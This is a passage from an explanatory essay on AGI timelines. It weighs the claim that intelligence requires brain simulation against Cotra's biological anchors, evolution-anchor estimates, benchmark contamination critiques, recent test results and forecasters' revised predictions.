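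The small networks come closest to Krakauer's standard, particularly the one that adds on clocks and the one with an accurate map of Manhattan. In both, researchers identified a compact representation and changed the network's behaviour by altering that representation. Large language models only partly meet the standard, because the circuits researchers understand explain particular answers and not the models' general ability.

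Krakauer and colleagues would still call most of this emergent capability rather than emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. For Krakauer's group, intelligence means doing more with less, as physicists did when they applied the idea of an inverse square law to gravity, electricity and sound. Vafa's orbit network instead used a different law of gravity for each group of solar systems.

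An AGI defined by its performance doesn't have to be efficient, but it does have to handle unfamiliar problems, and a network that relies on a separate rule for every situation will probably do that badly. This is a reason to doubt that good scores on familiar tasks will lead to AGI, but not a reason to think that a machine needs neurons. The networks with better maps and better representations of force differed in their training data or design, and none had more biological detail.

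We often predict what someone will do from her beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about her neurons. This is Krakauer and colleagues' main example of emergence in people, and they call it an effective theory of human behaviour. If they are right, at least some intelligent behaviour can be predicted without simulating the brain's parts.

Large language models would still have all their current abilities if they turned out to have no simple internal organisation. A defender of the copying premise might hope for that finding, because then only brains would have the kind of emergence that matters.

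## What the argument implies for near-term artificial general intelligence

Most people who expect AGI soon expect it to come from better neural networks, not from a simulated brain. The four-premise argument is a reason for them to expect a longer wait only if the copying premise is true. If it is, the length of the wait depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

### From premises to dates

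The supercomputer El Capitan is already fast enough to run Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model of a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. If supercomputers improved at that pace, they could run a model with compartments and ion channels in real time after about 25 years, a model with chemical concentrations after about 45, and a model that tracks every molecule after about 166, though the trend is unlikely to last that long.

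A richer project could buy more machines and start sooner. But these dates account only for hardware. Researchers would also have to measure a human brain in enough detail to fill in the model, and nobody can reliably predict when they will be able to do that.

| Premises | Further assumption | What follows for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| All four are true | Nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of a brain | Impossible |
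| All four are true | The model needs ion channels or chemistry | Probably decades away |
| Only fidelity is false | Crude neurons are enough | Computers may be fast enough, so the date depends on brain measurements |
| Only no-shortcut is false | A brain has a usable effective theory | The date depends on when someone finds it |
| Only emergence is false | A separable component produces intelligence | The date depends on when someone identifies it |
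| Copying is false | None | No bearing on the date |

A forecaster who is unsure about the premises can still take the argument into account. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that all four are true, and that if they are, AGI will not arrive by 2040. If she would otherwise put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, her forecast should fall to 0.8 × 60% = 48%. To bring it below 10%, she would have to be more than 83% confident that all four premises are true.

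### The brain as a measure of computing power

Some well-known forecasts use the brain only to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

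A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train one. Her target was a "transformative" model, whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula gives a total number of operations (FLOP), not a speed:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

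F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of weights, and KP^α is the number of rounds of feedback that a network of that size needs. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H might be a second for predicting the next word and years for some long-term planning.

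Cotra's central estimate for F, the computation the model performs per subjective second, is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. If the model needed 3 × 10¹⁴ rounds of feedback lasting 30 subjective seconds each, training would take about 10³² FLOP. If each round lasted a subjective year, training would take about a million times more computation. She considered the length of each round, which she calls the horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty.

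She combined six estimates, called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median and weight for each. The remaining 10% of the weight is reserved for the possibility that all six are much too low.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
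| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after days to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor started much lower. As *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains, 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra adjusted the figure upwards, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and partly because existing systems were already close to that figure without being transformative.

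These estimates assume that a network can match a brain's abilities with a similar amount of computing, without simulating the brain or working the same way. Accepting the copying premise therefore means rejecting the anchors as well. Anyone who rejects the premise still has reason to treat the anchors cautiously because, as Open Philanthropy says of Carlsmith's estimate, the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's.

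### Running evolution again

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a very long training run. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing as many operations as a nematode worm, or about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

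Today's human population adds about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than the worms' 10²⁵, and humans did not exist for most of evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier. They assumed that 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. Their answer was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the factors they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The range is wide because they did not know how detailed the simulated neurons had to be. The low figure assumes models that treat groups of neurons as single units, and the high one assumes multi-compartment neurons. With the corrected low end, a year at these speeds takes 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's total is enough only for very crude neurons.

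Engineers could probably produce intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might need less computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good way to narrow that range.

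They also warned that a second run of evolution might fail to produce intelligence. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved, so our own existence does not show that success is likely.

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, which strongly supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers. Since every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, coming from one is not by itself evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

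Abilities that evolved more than once are then better evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved complex learning and tool use. This makes some of the later steps towards intelligence look less difficult. But the common ancestor already had a nervous system. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so the first neurons could still have required extraordinary luck.

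### The cost of a simulated world

Sempere objects that the evolution anchor includes the operations inside animals' nervous systems but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment those nervous systems respond to. He estimates that a world like Minecraft's takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to run, whereas an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere might be far beyond current supercomputers.

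Cotra had considered how much computing the environment would need. Supplying text to a model takes almost none, and she understood that game-playing programs used about as much computing as the games themselves. She thought the model would probably use most of the computing even in a rich simulated world, so her formula has no term for the environment. But she was not very confident of this, and in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that data and environments could delay progress even when developers could afford the computing.

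One reader replied to Sempere with a rough calculation that if simulating the nervous systems takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment hardly changes the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would provide about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. Giving each worm its own graphics card would raise the total about ten-million-fold. Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly, since animals and objects move between squares.

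This applies the same fidelity premise to the environment instead of the brain. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating a world down to its smallest particles would take far too much computation. They think it more plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That seems right, but nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be.

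In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but made little progress. They instead calculated how much computation all the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. The answer was 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a whole human body. These figures suggest that nervous systems did not compute much more than Cotra estimated, but they don't limit how much computation it would take to simulate wind and water.

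The objection matters most to people who use the evolution anchor as a ceiling. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that even the highest anchors would probably become affordable this century if computing kept improving as Cotra expected. An environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate could raise that ceiling by many orders of magnitude. The objection has little effect on forecasts for the next decade, because developers train language models on existing text and don't need to simulate the world that produced it.

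### How the anchors fared

The largest published estimates of training compute are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Developers rarely disclose these numbers, and newer models may have used more. Grok 4's total is 500 times the lifetime anchor's original estimate of the computing a brain does in 30 years, but the evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's total.

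The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and newer ones need fewer operations for the same result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median but about 800 times less than the short-horizon anchor's.

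Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. That forecast now looks too slow, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate is 200%. She based the 30% figure mostly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. According to Astral Codex Ten, computing power adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 230.

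If growth continued at the faster rate, the 2025 figure would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about five years. John Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a similar result, with AGI arriving in 2030.

These revisions don't confirm the anchors. The predicted growth rates proved too low, but the predicted amount of computing at which AGI should appear hasn't been tested. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in that amount changes the date by only about a year, so the forecast depends heavily on how long such growth can last.

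### Contaminated and flawed benchmarks

Training compute measures what developers put into a model. People usually judge how general a model is by its benchmark scores, but Landgrebe and Smith argued in October 2026 that these scores are poor evidence of generality.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that these solutions had been in their training data.

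Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, but tests that reject correct programs make it look worse. The audit also concentrated on problems that models failed, and the flawed ones it found make up about 16% of the full set of 500, not 59.4%.

Leading models scored only about 23% on the newer SWE-bench Pro when it was released. Its code is less likely to be in training data, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that its longer and harder tasks explain part of the drop.

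Landgrebe and Smith make similar criticisms of other tests. In some multiple-choice exams, models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

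The criticism in the audits is most damaging to public tests with fixed questions. The critics also concede that a bad test can't show that an ability is absent, so the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines without providing evidence against it.

### New and private problems

Landgrebe and Smith expect tests with unseen, regularly renewed problems to show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training data. So far, results from some of the best tests of this kind have contradicted that expectation.

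ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software. The same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so the score depends heavily on the software used with the model. Developers can also prepare their systems with similar games, which makes the test less novel over time even if the test environments stay hidden.

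FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. This is impressive, but Landgrebe and Smith's criticism could still apply. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI, which paid for much of the test, has had access to many of the questions.

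Models' unreliability is a more serious weakness than their trouble with hard tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. That length rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in 2026. But a model that succeeds half the time would complete five such tasks in a row only about 3% of the time.

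Models also struggle when a problem has no automatic check. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that running an experiment and doing good research are different abilities. Landgrebe and Smith similarly blame AI-written code for outages and higher maintenance costs. They accept in a footnote, however, that language models are very effective at programming when people review their work carefully.

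These failures are good reasons to doubt that current systems match people across most cognitive tasks. But they give little support to the copying premise, because the same kind of system has gone from failing several difficult tests almost completely to scoring high on them without becoming more like a brain.

### Forecasters who disagree

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. The original model relied on METR's measurements of programming tasks, not a comparison with the brain.

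Others who take rapid progress seriously expect a longer wait. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) says AI agents may match people on months-long research projects in under a decade if recent trends hold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much more cautious. In a survey published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Part of the gap comes from a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could replace a company's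 programmers years before it qualified.

Forecasters can also interpret the same evidence differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes how some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Of the forecasts and objections discussed here, only Landgrebe and Smith's depends on the claim that a machine must reproduce the brain, and they give no date because they think AGI will never arrive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but he wants to build different learning systems rather than simulate a brain. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has put AGI about a decade away because of what current agents still can't do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists may have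 had many reasons for their answers.

### Abilities nobody predicted

Forecasters have a mixed record even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

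Individual forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that three people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* moved their forecasts for a superhuman programmer to later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra explains that she soon judged her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

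The no-shortcut premise may apply to training. If developers must train some networks to find out what they can do, forecasts of both early and late arrival become less certain. Networks became able to do three-digit addition as they grew larger, although few people could have predicted when. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, might also emerge in larger networks, or it might need an idea that nobody has had yet. Anyone confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 needs a reason to expect that larger networks will gain this ability, and anyone confident that it won't arrive before 2060 needs a reason to rule that out.
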